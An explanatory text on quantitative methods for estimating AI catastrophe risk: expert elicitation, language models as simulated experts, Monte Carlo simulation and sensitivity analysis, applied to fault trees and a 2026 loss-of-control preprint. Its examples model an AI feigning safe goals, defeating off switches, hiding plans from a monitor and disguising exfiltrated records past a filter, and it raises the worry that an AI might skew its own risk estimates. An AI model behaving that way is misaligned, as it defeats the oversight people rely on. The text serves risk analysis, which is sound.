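The two rounds with a discussion in between are a version of the *Delphi method*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In the classic form, experts answer separately and give their reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers, usually over several rounds. The anonymity should keep a senior or confident person from swaying the rest. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), a three-round study takes three to four months. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 assessment of five power plants involved several hundred experts and took several years.

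Experts' estimates often move closer together over the rounds. This may happen because one expert pointed out something the others had missed, or because people dislike being the outlier. The final numbers look the same either way, so agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), Roger Cooke proposed testing experts by also asking them questions from the same field as the questions of interest, to which the analyst already knows the answers. For each question, the experts give three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If an expert is well calibrated, then over 20 test questions, about one true answer should fall below the lowest value, nine in each of the two middle intervals, and one above the highest.

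| | Below lowest | Lower middle | Upper middle | Above highest | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert A | 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

To calculate the score, write $p_i$ for the expected share in each interval (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05) and $s_i$ for the actual share. The mismatch is

$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln \frac{s_i}{p_i}.$$

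With $N$ questions, the calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a mismatch at least this large by chance. The analyst finds it by looking up $2NI$ in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can be well calibrated by giving wide ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Expert B's ranges were so narrow that half of the true answers fell outside them, so B's opinion would get almost no weight.

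For AI, it is difficult to find test questions close enough to the real ones that skill at the first suggests skill at the second. A glaciologist who accurately estimates last decade's melting will plausibly also make a better estimate for 2100. But an AI expert might predict next year's benchmark scores very well and still have no special insight into whether a trillion-dollar accident would lead governments to act. Murray and colleagues gave their experts some simple calibration exercises but weighted all the experts equally.

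### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose three experts put the probability of some event at 1%, 10% and 50%. The average of their estimates is 20%, the median is 10%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 9%. The average depends mostly on the highest estimate, while the median would still be 10% if the third expert had said 99%. None of these methods is correct in general, so an analyst should say which one they used.

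Averaging the experts' estimates at each step of a tree and then multiplying the averages can give a result that is far too low, as it did in the example with the competent and incompetent institutions. Murray and colleagues avoid this by taking all the inputs for one calculation from the same expert and combining only the results.

Sometimes it is better to keep experts' estimates separate than to combine them. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) used the ASI-PATH fault tree to represent a published dispute between Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. They disagreed about whether people could tell what values an AI held, whether people could give it values they would approve of, and whether it might come to such values by itself. When numbers for both positions were entered in the tree, the estimated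 risk of catastrophe varied widely. How strictly an AI should be confined also depended on the balance between the first two points. Averaging the two men's overall estimates would have hidden which of their disagreements mattered for that decision.

Estimates still vary widely, as those for Carlsmith's six premises showed. Forecasts of when general AI will arrive, which affect the first branch of many trees, also differ. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), reported a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100. In July 2026, the forecast on the site Metaculus for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. Some of the gap exists because the questions differ. The Institute used a demanding standard, asking about AI that beats nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical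 occupation. An analyst using a date from either source would have to check that the event in the question is the event on the tree.

### Language models as experts

Because experts are scarce and slow, several researchers have tried replacing them with language models. They tell the model to answer as, for example, a malware specialist or a former intelligence analyst, give it the evidence, and collect estimates from several such *personas*.

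Lorenz and Fritz tested this on questions with known answers. They gave a panel of five personas the benchmark scores of various AI agents, withheld one score, and had the panel estimate it. With two leading models of 2025, the estimates were off by about five percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents' scores. Two of the three benchmarks came out after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorised those results. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and the benchmarks, the estimates became little better than noise, as we would expect if the models were using relevant information.

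This is encouraging, but the task was easier than estimating probabilities for a risk model, because the panel could see the scores of many similar agents and nobody has a list of similar catastrophes. The ranges were also poor, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz then used language models to repeat three studies in which human experts had given estimates. One study concerned the chance that criminals with AI would succeed in developing malware. Two human panels differed by 17 percentage points on average, while one of the language models differed from the first panel by only five. In a study of sea-level rise, both models estimated that melting ice would contribute about 65 millimetres by 2050 under strong warming, roughly half the human figure. The two models' estimates for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6. The models generally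 agreed with the experts near known baselines and diverged from them on long extrapolations and open-ended counts.

Murray and colleagues found much the same in their ransomware scenario. The models' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In some cases, multiplying through the risk model made the human estimate of the increase in total risk more than ten times the models' estimate, and nobody knows which was closer to the truth.

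The personas provide much less variety than a human panel. In Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware comparison, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, and the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After a round of feedback, the personas differed by only 0.5 points, while the models still differed by 4.4. Five personas on one model are a little like five safeguards that one team tuned on the same test cases, so their agreement is weak evidence. An analyst would learn more from running a second model.

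A clear advantage of a simulated panel is that the analyst can run it again. Four of the five personas on each model gave oddly low figures for the ransom in a successful attack. The briefing listed a 30% chance that the victim pays and a typical payment of $550,000. The personas' written reasoning showed that they had started from the product, $165,000, but Lorenz and Fritz wanted the payment itself. After they reworded the question, the gap with the human experts largely closed. An analyst with a human panel would have had to find the ambiguity and then persuade busy people to start again.

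Jackson and colleagues raise a more basic worry, that the method uses AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems. The systems' estimates reflect whatever their developers trained them on, and a sufficiently capable system might recognise what its estimates are for and deliberately skew them. Nothing in these studies suggests that this happened. But an analyst can check for it only where the true answers are known, and they aren't known for the most important questions.

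### Checking the numbers

Jackson and colleagues drew their list of problems partly from a workshop with 22 experts, and better calculation would solve few of them. The experts wanted benchmarks built for particular risk scenarios and common standards for reporting results. Jackson and colleagues attribute the heavy use of expert judgement partly to tests that measure the wrong things. They also note that few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, and that experts struggle to give informed estimates when they have no data to start from. It is still an open question whether good general forecasters could replace these experts on technical questions.

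The usual way to validate a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened, as insurers do with floods. AI catastrophes have no such record, and waiting for data would defeat the purpose of modelling the risk. The workshop did not resolve this problem. One partial answer was to run several models with different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the expected damage and still rank the same safeguard first, which is enough for some decisions. But both could contain the same mistake, so their agreement would not validate them. Another suggestion was to record the assumption behind each number and revise the number when something undermines that assumption, such as a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, rather than on a fixed date.

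Branches can also be validated one at a time. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps people with a task, so that the results can prove the predictions wrong. This would also supply the test questions that Cooke's method needs. However, the trials would have to be large. Hong and colleagues' interval of 0.74 to 2.62 is consistent with both a prediction of no effect and a prediction of a doubling.

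## How uncertain inputs become an uncertain result

Calculating a fault tree or event tree requires one number for each input, but the evidence usually gives a range. Working it out once with every input at its lowest value and again with every input at its highest gives two limits, but doesn't show how likely the values between them are. *Monte Carlo simulation* estimates those likelihoods by recalculating the tree many times, each time drawing the inputs at random from their distributions.

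The company's event tree gave 2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.04 leaks a year. Suppose the analyst now thinks the monitor's failure probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3 and the filter's anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15, with the original values of 0.2 and 0.1 most likely. A common way to express this is a *triangular distribution*, which rises in a straight line from the lowest value to the most likely one, then falls in a straight line to the highest.

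To draw a value, the computer picks a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and finds the value that has a share $u$ of the distribution below it. For a lowest value $a$, a likeliest value $c$ and a highest value $b$, that is

$$x = \begin{cases} a + \sqrt{u(b-a)(c-a)} & \text{if } u \le \dfrac{c-a}{b-a}, \\[2ex] b - \sqrt{(1-u)(b-a)(b-c)} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If $u$ is 0.08 for the monitor, its failure probability in this run is $0.1 + \sqrt{0.08 \times 0.2 \times 0.1} = 0.14$. If $u$ is 0.82 for the filter, the second line of the formula gives a failure probability of 0.12. The first run therefore produces 2 × 0.14 × 0.12, or about 0.034 leaks a year. The computer repeats this 10,000 times with new random numbers and sorts the results. The median is the middle result, and the 500th results from each end are the limits of a 90% interval, which here runs from about 0.022 to 0.061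 leaks a year.

More runs bring the output closer to what the model implies, and the sampling error halves each time the number of runs quadruples. But extra runs add no evidence about monitors or filters, so they can't correct a range that the analyst got wrong.

### Why the mean of a product is above its median

Suppose two safeguards are each either good, failing 10% of the time, or bad, failing 90% of the time. Nobody knows which, but each is equally likely to be good or bad, regardless of the other's quality, so each has an average failure probability of 0.5.

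| First safeguard | Second safeguard | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| good | good | 0.01 |
| good | bad | 0.09 |
| bad | good | 0.09 |
| bad | bad | 0.81 |

The mean of the last column is 0.25, which is 0.5 × 0.5, but the median is only 0.09. One high value and one low value give 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so they don't cancel out to 0.25. Three of the four cases are well below the mean, and the fourth is high enough to bring the mean up to 0.25.

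This effect grows with the number of uncertain factors. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. With many independent factors, that sum roughly follows a bell curve, and the product then has an approximately *lognormal* distribution, for which

$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{s^2/2},$$

where $s^2$ is the sum of the variances of the factors' logarithms. If an analyst is 90% sure of a factor to within three times either way, its mean is about 1.25 times its median. The product of six such factors has a mean about 3.8 times its median. (Probabilities close to one don't fit this formula, because they have no room to triple.)

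The mean is the right summary for an analyst who wants the probability of the accident. If many companies each bought a pair of safeguards like those in the table, both safeguards would fail in about a quarter of the attempts across all the companies, though most pairs would fail together much less often.

### Carlsmith's structure with 42 people's answers

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), Bates argued that researchers had overlooked this effect when estimating AI risk. Bates, who also modelled the race between safety and catastrophe, surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk. They gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's premises. The questions assumed the invention of general AI and excluded cases in which someone orders an AI to wipe out humanity.

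In each of 5,000 runs, the computer picked one person's answer to each of the six questions, choosing the person afresh for each question, and multiplied the six answers. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no alien civilisations.

About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, while around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. One low answer was enough to make a run's result low. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth answer can't raise that. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and his headline figure was 1.6%. The Future Fund, which ran the essay contest he entered, had put the risk at 15% and named 3% as an estimate that would greatly change its plans.

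The headline figure is the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, you convert each run's probability $p$ into odds, $p/(1-p)$, multiply the odds from all $n$ runs, take the $n$th root and convert the result back into a probability. Other ways of summarising the same survey give very different figures.

| How the answers are combined | Risk |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds for each question, then multiply | 18.7% |
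| Mix different people's answers, then take the mean of the runs | 9.7% |
| Mix different people's answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the mean | 17.3% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |

Critics objected first to the choice of average. In 7.6% of the runs, the risk was above 35%. If each run represents a way the world might be, those runs alone add at least 2.7 percentage points (0.076 × 0.35) to the overall probability, so it can't be 1.6%. One critic illustrated the problem with a bet that you win only if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second is equally likely to be one that lands heads 98% of the time or one that does so 2% of the time. Your chance of winning is either 49% or 1%, so the overall chance is 25%, and a fair bet would be priced on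 that figure. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%.

Some people defended the geometric mean of odds here because it has a good record for combining the opinions of several forecasters. But a forecaster's opinion is different from a possible state of the world. Bates only weakly preferred his average and said that the spread of results was the main point.

The comparison with aliens also has limits, because it involves the mean of a count rather than of a probability. In an illustration by the blogger Scott Alexander, God tosses a coin and creates either 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The mean is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that no civilisations exist, so the mean is a poor guide to whether there are any. In Bates's model, each run gives the probability of a catastrophe, so the mean of the runs is the overall probability of one.

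When each answer is drawn independently, the mean can be calculated without a simulation, because the mean of the product equals the product of the means. Multiplying the arithmetic means of the six sets of answers gives 9.74%, close to the 9.65% from the 5,000 simulation runs. The difference between these figures and 1.6% comes entirely from the choice of average.

The more serious objection is that mixing people's answers removes any connection between one person's answers to different steps. Suppose one person gives 10% for all six steps and another gives 99%. Their own products are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If the computer mixes their answers step by step, the mean falls to 2.6%, because most runs include some of the 10% answers. Mixing makes sense only if each person could be right about some steps and wrong about others, for unrelated reasons. If they disagree because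 one of them thinks AI is generally easier to control, each person's answers should be kept together.

Bates agreed that this was the strongest argument against applying the method to AI. He checked the correlations between the answers and judged them too weak to overturn his conclusion. The correlations still affect the mean, which rises from 9.7% to 17.3% in the table when each person's answers are kept together, although gaps in some people's answers may account for part of the difference.

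Mixing also spreads the influence of unusual answers. If one of the 42 respondents gives extremely low answers to three of the six questions, that person makes up 2.4% of the sample, but at least one of those answers appears in about 7% of the runs. When Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

Finally, the spread of the runs measures disagreement between people, not uncertainty about the world. If everyone surveyed answered 50% to a question, the simulation would treat that step as having no uncertainty. Yet some might think the outcome depends on chance, while others might think it is either nearly certain or nearly impossible and have no idea which. Bates didn't let respondents enter a range, and some told him they couldn't express their view in one figure.

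### A 2026 estimate of loss of control

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026), a preprint that has not gone through peer review, applies simulation to a complete bow-tie. It estimates a 12.8% chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. That interval is very narrow for such a question, and the preprint itself cites a range of 10% to 80% from another group of experts.

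The left side of the bow-tie has six threats and 17 preventive barriers. For each threat, the model multiplies the chance that it arises by the failure probabilities of its barriers, then adds the six products. The appendix lists every input, so anyone can repeat the calculation with the central values.

| Threat | Chance it arises | Barriers' failure probabilities | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves itself recursively | 0.15 | 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.45 | 0.0162 |
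| AI gathers power and resources | 0.18 | 0.50 × 0.55 × 0.40 | 0.0198 |
| AI pretends to have safe goals | 0.20 | 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 | 0.0270 |
| AI's values become impossible to correct | 0.12 | 0.55 × 0.50 × 0.45 | 0.0149 |
| AI defeats its off switches | 0.14 | 0.65 × 0.60 × 0.40 | 0.0218 |
| People use an obedient AI as a weapon | 0.10 | 0.45 × 0.55 | 0.0248 |
| Total | | | 0.124 |

The reported median is slightly higher than 0.124 because the ranges for four of the threats extend further upwards than downwards. Adding the products treats the threats as mutually exclusive. An OR gate for independent threats would give 0.118, so this simplification makes little difference.

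Each input has a triangular distribution. The first threat, for example, ranges from 0.10 to 0.20. Every barrier's range extends 0.1 on either side of its central value, which looks more like a convention than a measurement. The simulation draws all 23 inputs independently, 1,000 times.

A typical run of that kind has some inputs above their central values and others below, so the errors largely cancel, first among the factors within each product and then among the six products in the sum. The chance that all 23 inputs fall above their medians in the same run is 1 in $2^{23}$, or about one in 8.4 million. The 1,000 runs therefore almost certainly never tested what would happen if every estimate were too optimistic.

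Drawing the inputs independently from the published ranges gives an interval of about 11% to 15%, slightly wider than the one reported. If all the estimates err in the same direction and to the same degree, the 90% interval is roughly 6% to 24%, more than five times as wide as the reported one. The total is 6.4% when every input is at the 5th percentile of its own distribution, and 23.5% when every input is at the 95th. At the outer limits of all the ranges, the total runs from 4.3% to 30%.

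The truth is probably somewhere between complete independence and complete agreement. If six equal contributions each have a typical error of $s$, and the correlation between any two errors is $\rho$, the typical error of their average is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1 + 5\rho}{6}}.$$

With no correlation this is 0.41$s$, and with a correlation of 0.5 it is 0.76$s$, nearly twice as large. Adding more contributions wouldn't remove the shared part of the error, just as adding more safeguards doesn't remove a shared cause of failure.

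### Why the errors are likely to be shared

The 17 barriers include repeats, so there are only 11 different ones. Techniques for keeping advanced AI aligned with human goals appear under three threats, each time with a failure probability of 0.45. Limits on computing power also appear three times, and interpretability (examining how an AI works inside) and international governance appear twice each. If 0.45 is too low for alignment techniques under one threat, it is presumably too low under the other two. But in a single run, the simulation can draw a high failure probability for these techniques under one threat and a low one under another.

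Drawing one value for each repeated barrier would correct this, but it would widen the interval only modestly, to about 10.8%–15.3%. Shared sources could have a larger effect, because most of the inputs come from the same few works, including Carlsmith's report, Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, a survey by AI Impacts and reports by Gladstone AI and the RAND Corporation. For 11 of the 17 barriers, the preprint's figures are inferred from more general statements, and its appendix notes that there is "no direct quote" for them.

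The preprint bases several inputs on Carlsmith's 40% for his third premise, that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones. It cites this figure for the failure of alignment techniques and the failure of training that makes an AI accept correction, and uses it to estimate how often an AI will pretend to have safe goals. Carlsmith's premise doesn't directly measure any of these, and if his 40% is too optimistic, several inputs are too low at once.

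The shared sources also weaken the preprint's finding that its result agrees with expert estimates. The preprint cites medians of 5% to 14% from the AI Impacts survey, which also supplied some of its inputs, so some of the agreement comes from using the same source.

The preprint clearly states that it assumes independent barriers, and it warns that linked failures could make the risk higher. Such links would matter even if every estimate were right. In the extreme case, the most reliable barrier against a threat would fail only when the others had failed, so the others would add no protection. For an AI that pretends to have safe goals, the probability that all three barriers fail would then rise from 0.135 (0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45) to 0.45. Doing the same for all six threats, with the same central values, raises the total from 12.4% to 37.7%.

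The preprint also describes its 12.8% as avoiding loss of control in about 87% of simulations. But each run calculated a probability of loss of control, which was near 13% in almost every run, and didn't simulate whether people kept or lost control.

### A severity score on the wrong scale

The right side of the bow-tie shows six consequences of losing control, each with a severity from 1 to 10 and its own barriers. *Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* reports an expected severity of 1.85, which it describes as conditional on loss of control, and concludes that the barriers would keep the average outcome in the low-to-moderate range.

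| Consequence | Chance the barriers fail, given loss of control | Severity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure collapses | 0.225 | 8 | 1.80 |
| Society and the economy break down | 0.275 | 7 | 1.93 |
| Whole populations lack resources | 0.225 | 8 | 1.80 |
| Non-human values become permanent | 0.390 | 9 | 3.51 |
| Humans lose their power or die out | 0.228 | 10 | 2.28 |
| Failures spread around the world | 0.275 | 10 | 2.75 |
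| Total | 1.618 | | 14.06 |

The conditional total is about 14, which is impossible for an average on a 10-point scale. Multiplying it by the 12.8% chance of losing control, as the preprint's formula does, gives 1.80, close to the reported 1.85. The published score is therefore low largely because it includes the cases in which people never lose control, and it doesn't measure how bad things would be if they did.

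Even the conditional total of 14 isn't a usable score. The six probabilities add up to about 1.6 because the consequences aren't mutually exclusive end states. The same disaster could, for example, destroy infrastructure and leave people without resources, and the sum would count it twice.

One way to repair the score is to count only the worst consequence that occurs. If the six consequences are independent, a loss of control has an 85% chance of causing at least one of them and a 44% chance of causing at least one rated 10. The average severity is about 7.9, counting zero when none occurs. Independence is as doubtful here as on the left side, but if it holds, the preprint's inputs imply that losing control would usually be very bad.

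## Finding the inputs that matter most

A Monte Carlo simulation gives a range for the result but doesn't show which inputs matter most. To find those, analysts use an *importance measure*, a number for how much one basic event contributes to the top event or could change it. The company's analyst made a rough comparison of this kind earlier and found that removing the password helped far more than perfecting the filter.

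The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2013 *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* lists five measures in regular use. Four of them need only three numbers: the top event's probability $Q$, its probability $Q(1_i)$ if basic event $i$ is certain to happen, and its probability $Q(0_i)$ if event $i$ can't happen.

- *Birnbaum importance*, $Q(1_i) - Q(0_i)$, is how fast the top event's probability changes as the basic event's probability changes.
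- *Fussell-Vesely importance*, $[Q - Q(0_i)]/Q$, is the share of the risk that passes through the event.
- *Risk reduction worth*, $Q/Q(0_i)$, is how many times smaller the risk would be if the event never happened.
- *Risk achievement worth*, $Q(1_i)/Q$, is how many times larger the risk would be if the event always happened.

For the company's fault tree, where $Q$ is 0.0119, they come out as follows.

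| Basic event | Probability | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk reduction worth | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent attempts the transfer | 0.2 | 0.060 | 100% | unlimited | 5.0 |
| Password is in a readable file | 0.05 | 0.198 | 83% | 6.0 | 16.8 |
| Monitor misjudges the transfer | 0.1 | 0.019 | 16% | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Filter has the wrong settings | 0.1 | 0.019 | 16% | 1.2 | 2.4 |

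The attempt ranks first on Fussell-Vesely importance, because no leak can happen without it. The password ranks first on Birnbaum importance and risk achievement worth, because finding it defeats both safeguards at once. Haugen and Rausand point out in *Importance of Basic Events* that an event's Birnbaum importance doesn't depend on its own probability, which they regard as a possible weakness. The password's Birnbaum importance would be 0.198 even if the chance of its being in the file were one in a million.

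Fussell-Vesely importance and risk reduction worth rank events in the same order, since one is a simple function of the other. Both suit an analyst looking for something to improve. Risk achievement worth suits one who wants to know which safeguards the company most needs to maintain. In a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) drew this distinction between a feature's importance for reducing risk further and its importance for keeping risk at its present level.

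### The barriers against loss of control

The same formulas apply to the 2026 preprint on loss of human control, whose central values give a probability of 12.4% by 2070. Here each barrier counts as one event, even if it appears under several threats.

| Barrier | Failure probability | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk reduction worth | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment techniques | 0.45 | 0.129 | 46.6% | 1.87 | 1.57 |
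| Limits on computing power | 0.40 | 0.145 | 46.5% | 1.87 | 1.70 |
| International governance | 0.55 | 0.081 | 35.8% | 1.56 | 1.29 |
| Interpretability | 0.50 | 0.084 | 33.6% | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| Training to accept correction | 0.60 | 0.045 | 21.7% | 1.28 | 1.14 |
| Access controls | 0.45 | 0.055 | 19.9% | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| Hardware failsafe | 0.65 | 0.034 | 17.6% | 1.21 | 1.09 |
| Redundant off switches | 0.60 | 0.036 | 17.6% | 1.21 | 1.12 |
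| Tests and audits | 0.50 | 0.040 | 15.9% | 1.19 | 1.16 |
| Containment | 0.60 | 0.027 | 13.0% | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| Oversight of the AI's values | 0.55 | 0.027 | 11.9% | 1.14 | 1.10 |

In this model, failures of alignment techniques and failures of limits on computing power each contribute to about 47% of the risk, so perfecting either safeguard would help almost equally. Losing the computing limits would raise the risk more, by a factor of 1.70 compared with 1.57 for alignment techniques, because the limits work 60% of the time and alignment techniques 55%.

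The Fussell-Vesely column adds up to about 280%. Most of the threats have three barriers, and perfecting any one of them would stop the threat, so the same risk counts towards all three. The percentages are therefore not shares of the total risk.

Importance measures also apply to the six threats. The threat with the highest Birnbaum importance, 0.25, is people using an obedient AI as a weapon, which has only two barriers against it. If that threat were certain to arise, the total risk would be 2.8 times as high.

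### Groups, scope and thresholds

In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's chairman, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that a group of components can matter even when no single member does. The loss-of-control tree shows a mild version of this. Its three entries for alignment techniques account for 13%, 22% and 12% of the risk individually, and 47% together.

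A group can also carry no more of the risk than each of its members does alone. The hardware failsafe and the redundant off switches each carry 17.6%, and so does the pair, because both guard against the same threat. On risk achievement worth, however, the pair's effect is greater than the sum of its members' effects. Losing the failsafe raises the risk by 9%, losing the off switches by 12%, and losing both by 27%.

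The committee also warned that importance measures depend heavily on what the model covers. In reactor studies, leaving out fires or accidents during shutdown distorts them. Suppose the loss-of-control tree lacks a route with a probability of 0.05 that bypasses every barrier. Adding it would cut alignment techniques' share of the risk from 47% to 33%. Their Birnbaum importance would stay at 0.129, as long as the model adds the new route's probability to the total. An analyst who suspects that a tree is incomplete should therefore trust Birnbaum importance more than the share of risk.

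The reactor applications that the committee reviewed used different thresholds for deciding which components mattered most. Some classified a component as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeded 0.005 and its risk achievement worth exceeded 2, or if it exceeded 0.1 on the first measure or 100 on the second. The committee could not say how any of these thresholds related to the actual risk of an accident. All 11 barriers against loss of control exceed 0.1 on Fussell-Vesely importance, so that threshold would classify every one of them as highly significant.

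Where possible, the committee preferred to calculate how much each option would change the risk, which is easy in a tree this small. If a research programme lowered the failure probability of alignment techniques from 0.45 to 0.40, the risk would fall by 0.129 × 0.05, or about 0.6 percentage points. For AI risk more broadly, Jackson and colleagues find few systematic ways to compare the importance of different scenarios, because most have no probabilities.

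### The tornado diagram

Importance measures set an event's probability to zero or one, which is often far outside the plausible range. To make a *tornado diagram*, the analyst instead moves one input, or one group of inputs, to its lowest and highest plausible values while holding the rest at their central values. The analyst then draws a bar from the lower result to the higher one. The bars are sorted with the longest at the top and the shortest at the bottom, so the chart is shaped like a tornado.

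The preprint's tornado diagram covers five groups of inputs. Changing the likelihoods of all six threats together had the largest effect, moving the risk from 8.2% to 17.9%. Changing the alignment techniques had the second largest, moving the risk by about 10.5% of the central estimate in either direction. Recalculating from the central values in the appendix gives much the same figures, and also shows how much the risk depends on barriers that the preprint didn't test.

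| Group | Change in risk, as reported | Change in risk, recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihoods of all six threats | −36% to +40% | −34% to +45% |
| Limits on computing power | not tested | ±11.6% |
| Alignment techniques | ±10.5% | ±10.4% |
| Interpretability | not tested | ±6.7% |
| International governance | about ±5–6% | ±6.5% |
| Hardware failsafe and off switches | about ±5–6% | −5% to +6% |
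| Access controls | about ±4% | ±4.4% |

The reported and recalculated changes for the threats differ mainly because the preprint measures them from its simulated mean of 12.8%, not from 12.4%. The resulting risks, 8.2% and 18.0% in the recalculation, are close to the preprint's.

The omission of computing limits is more serious. They would have replaced alignment techniques in second place, but readers can't tell that from the published chart. The preprint later recommends binding treaties on computing limits, so its sensitivity analysis leaves out one of its own recommended measures.

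The threats' first place also depends on how the inputs are grouped. The preprint varies all six threats at once but varies the barriers singly or in small groups. If all the barriers vary together, the risk runs from 6.6% to 20.8%, a longer bar than the threats'. If each threat varies alone, the longest bar is ±9.9%, for the use of an obedient AI as a weapon, which is shorter than the bars for computing limits and alignment techniques. The same inputs and ranges can therefore suggest that either threats or barriers matter most.

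In this model, the length of a single input's bar is its Birnbaum importance multiplied by the width of its range. The barriers' ranges all have the same width, so their bars rank in the same order as their Birnbaum importances. Someone less sure about alignment techniques might give them a range twice as wide, which would double their bar to about ±21% and put them well ahead of computing limits.

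The fifth measure in the NRC glossary, *uncertainty importance*, makes this dependence explicit. It is the Birnbaum importance multiplied by the standard deviation of the input's distribution, so an input scores highly only if the top event is sensitive to it and its value is uncertain. But the score is only as good as the ranges, and identical ranges don't show which barriers are least understood.

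### Inputs that matter only together

A tornado diagram can miss an input that matters only in combination with another. Suppose the company doesn't know whether its agent could hide its plans from the monitor, or whether it could disguise records so that the filter lets them through. The company gives each ability a 50% chance, independently of the other. If the agent has both abilities, 80% of its attempts to send out the database succeed; otherwise, none do.

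| Can hide its plans | Can disguise records | Share of attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 |
| yes | no | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 |
| yes | yes | 0.8 |

If the analyst's central case is an agent with neither ability, changing one input at a time leaves the result at zero. Both bars in the diagram then have zero length, as if neither ability mattered, even though the average success rate across the four cases is 20%.

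*Sobol indices* avoid this by considering the whole range of every input at once. They divide up the *variance* of the result, which is the average squared distance from its mean. In the example, the variance is 0.12. For a result $Y$ and an input $X_i$, the *first-order index* is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

To calculate the first-order index for the ability to hide plans, the analyst compares the expected success rate if the agent can hide its plans, which is 0.4, with the rate if it can't, which is zero. The variance of those two values is 0.04. Dividing that by the total variance of 0.12 gives an index of one third, so learning only whether the agent has this ability would remove a third of the variance on average.

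The *total index* also includes the input's interactions with others. Writing $X_{-i}$ for all the inputs except $X_i$, it is

$$S_{Ti} = \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{-i})]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

This is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew everything except $X_i$. If the agent can disguise records, the success rate is still either 0 or 0.8, which has a variance of 0.16. If it can't, the rate is zero and so is the variance. The average of the two variances is 0.08, so the total index is two thirds. By symmetry, the other ability has the same two indices. Each ability accounts for a third of the variance by itself, and the remaining third comes from their interaction.

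To reduce the uncertainty in the result as much as possible, an analyst who can investigate only one input should choose the one with the highest first-order index. An analyst who wants to simplify the model by fixing an input at a single value should first check that its total index is close to zero, because an input with a low first-order index might still matter in combination with others.

If the simulation of the loss-of-control tree draws one value for each repeated barrier and draws everything else independently, interactions account for only about 1% of the variance, because the ranges are narrow. Computing limits account for about 20%, alignment techniques for 17%, and the likelihood of people using an obedient AI as a weapon for 14%. The barriers together account for 60% and the threats for about 40%, the reverse of the order in the preprint's tornado diagram. If the simulation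 instead draws a repeated barrier separately under each threat, as the preprint's simulation did, some of the barriers' variation cancels out and the threats' share rises to 56%.

### When the inputs are correlated

The preprint's inputs share sources, so their errors are probably linked. Linked errors make Sobol indices hard to interpret. According to *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021), the first-order effects can then add up to more than the total variance, and the total effects can add up to less.

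An extreme version of the company's example has both problems. Suppose the agent has either both abilities or neither. Learning whether it has one ability then removes all the uncertainty, so each ability has a first-order index of 100%, and the two indices add up to 200%. But once the analyst knows about one ability, there is nothing left to learn from the other, so each has a total index of zero.

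Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, examine an alternative from game theory, where the *Shapley value* is a way to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Here the inputs are the members and the variance is what they share. Imagine learning the inputs one after another and crediting each with the additional share of the variance it explains. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley effect is the average over every possible order:

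$$\mathrm{Sh}_i = \sum_{u \subseteq -\{i\}} \frac{|u|!\,(d-|u|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[c(u \cup \{i\}) - c(u)\bigr].$$

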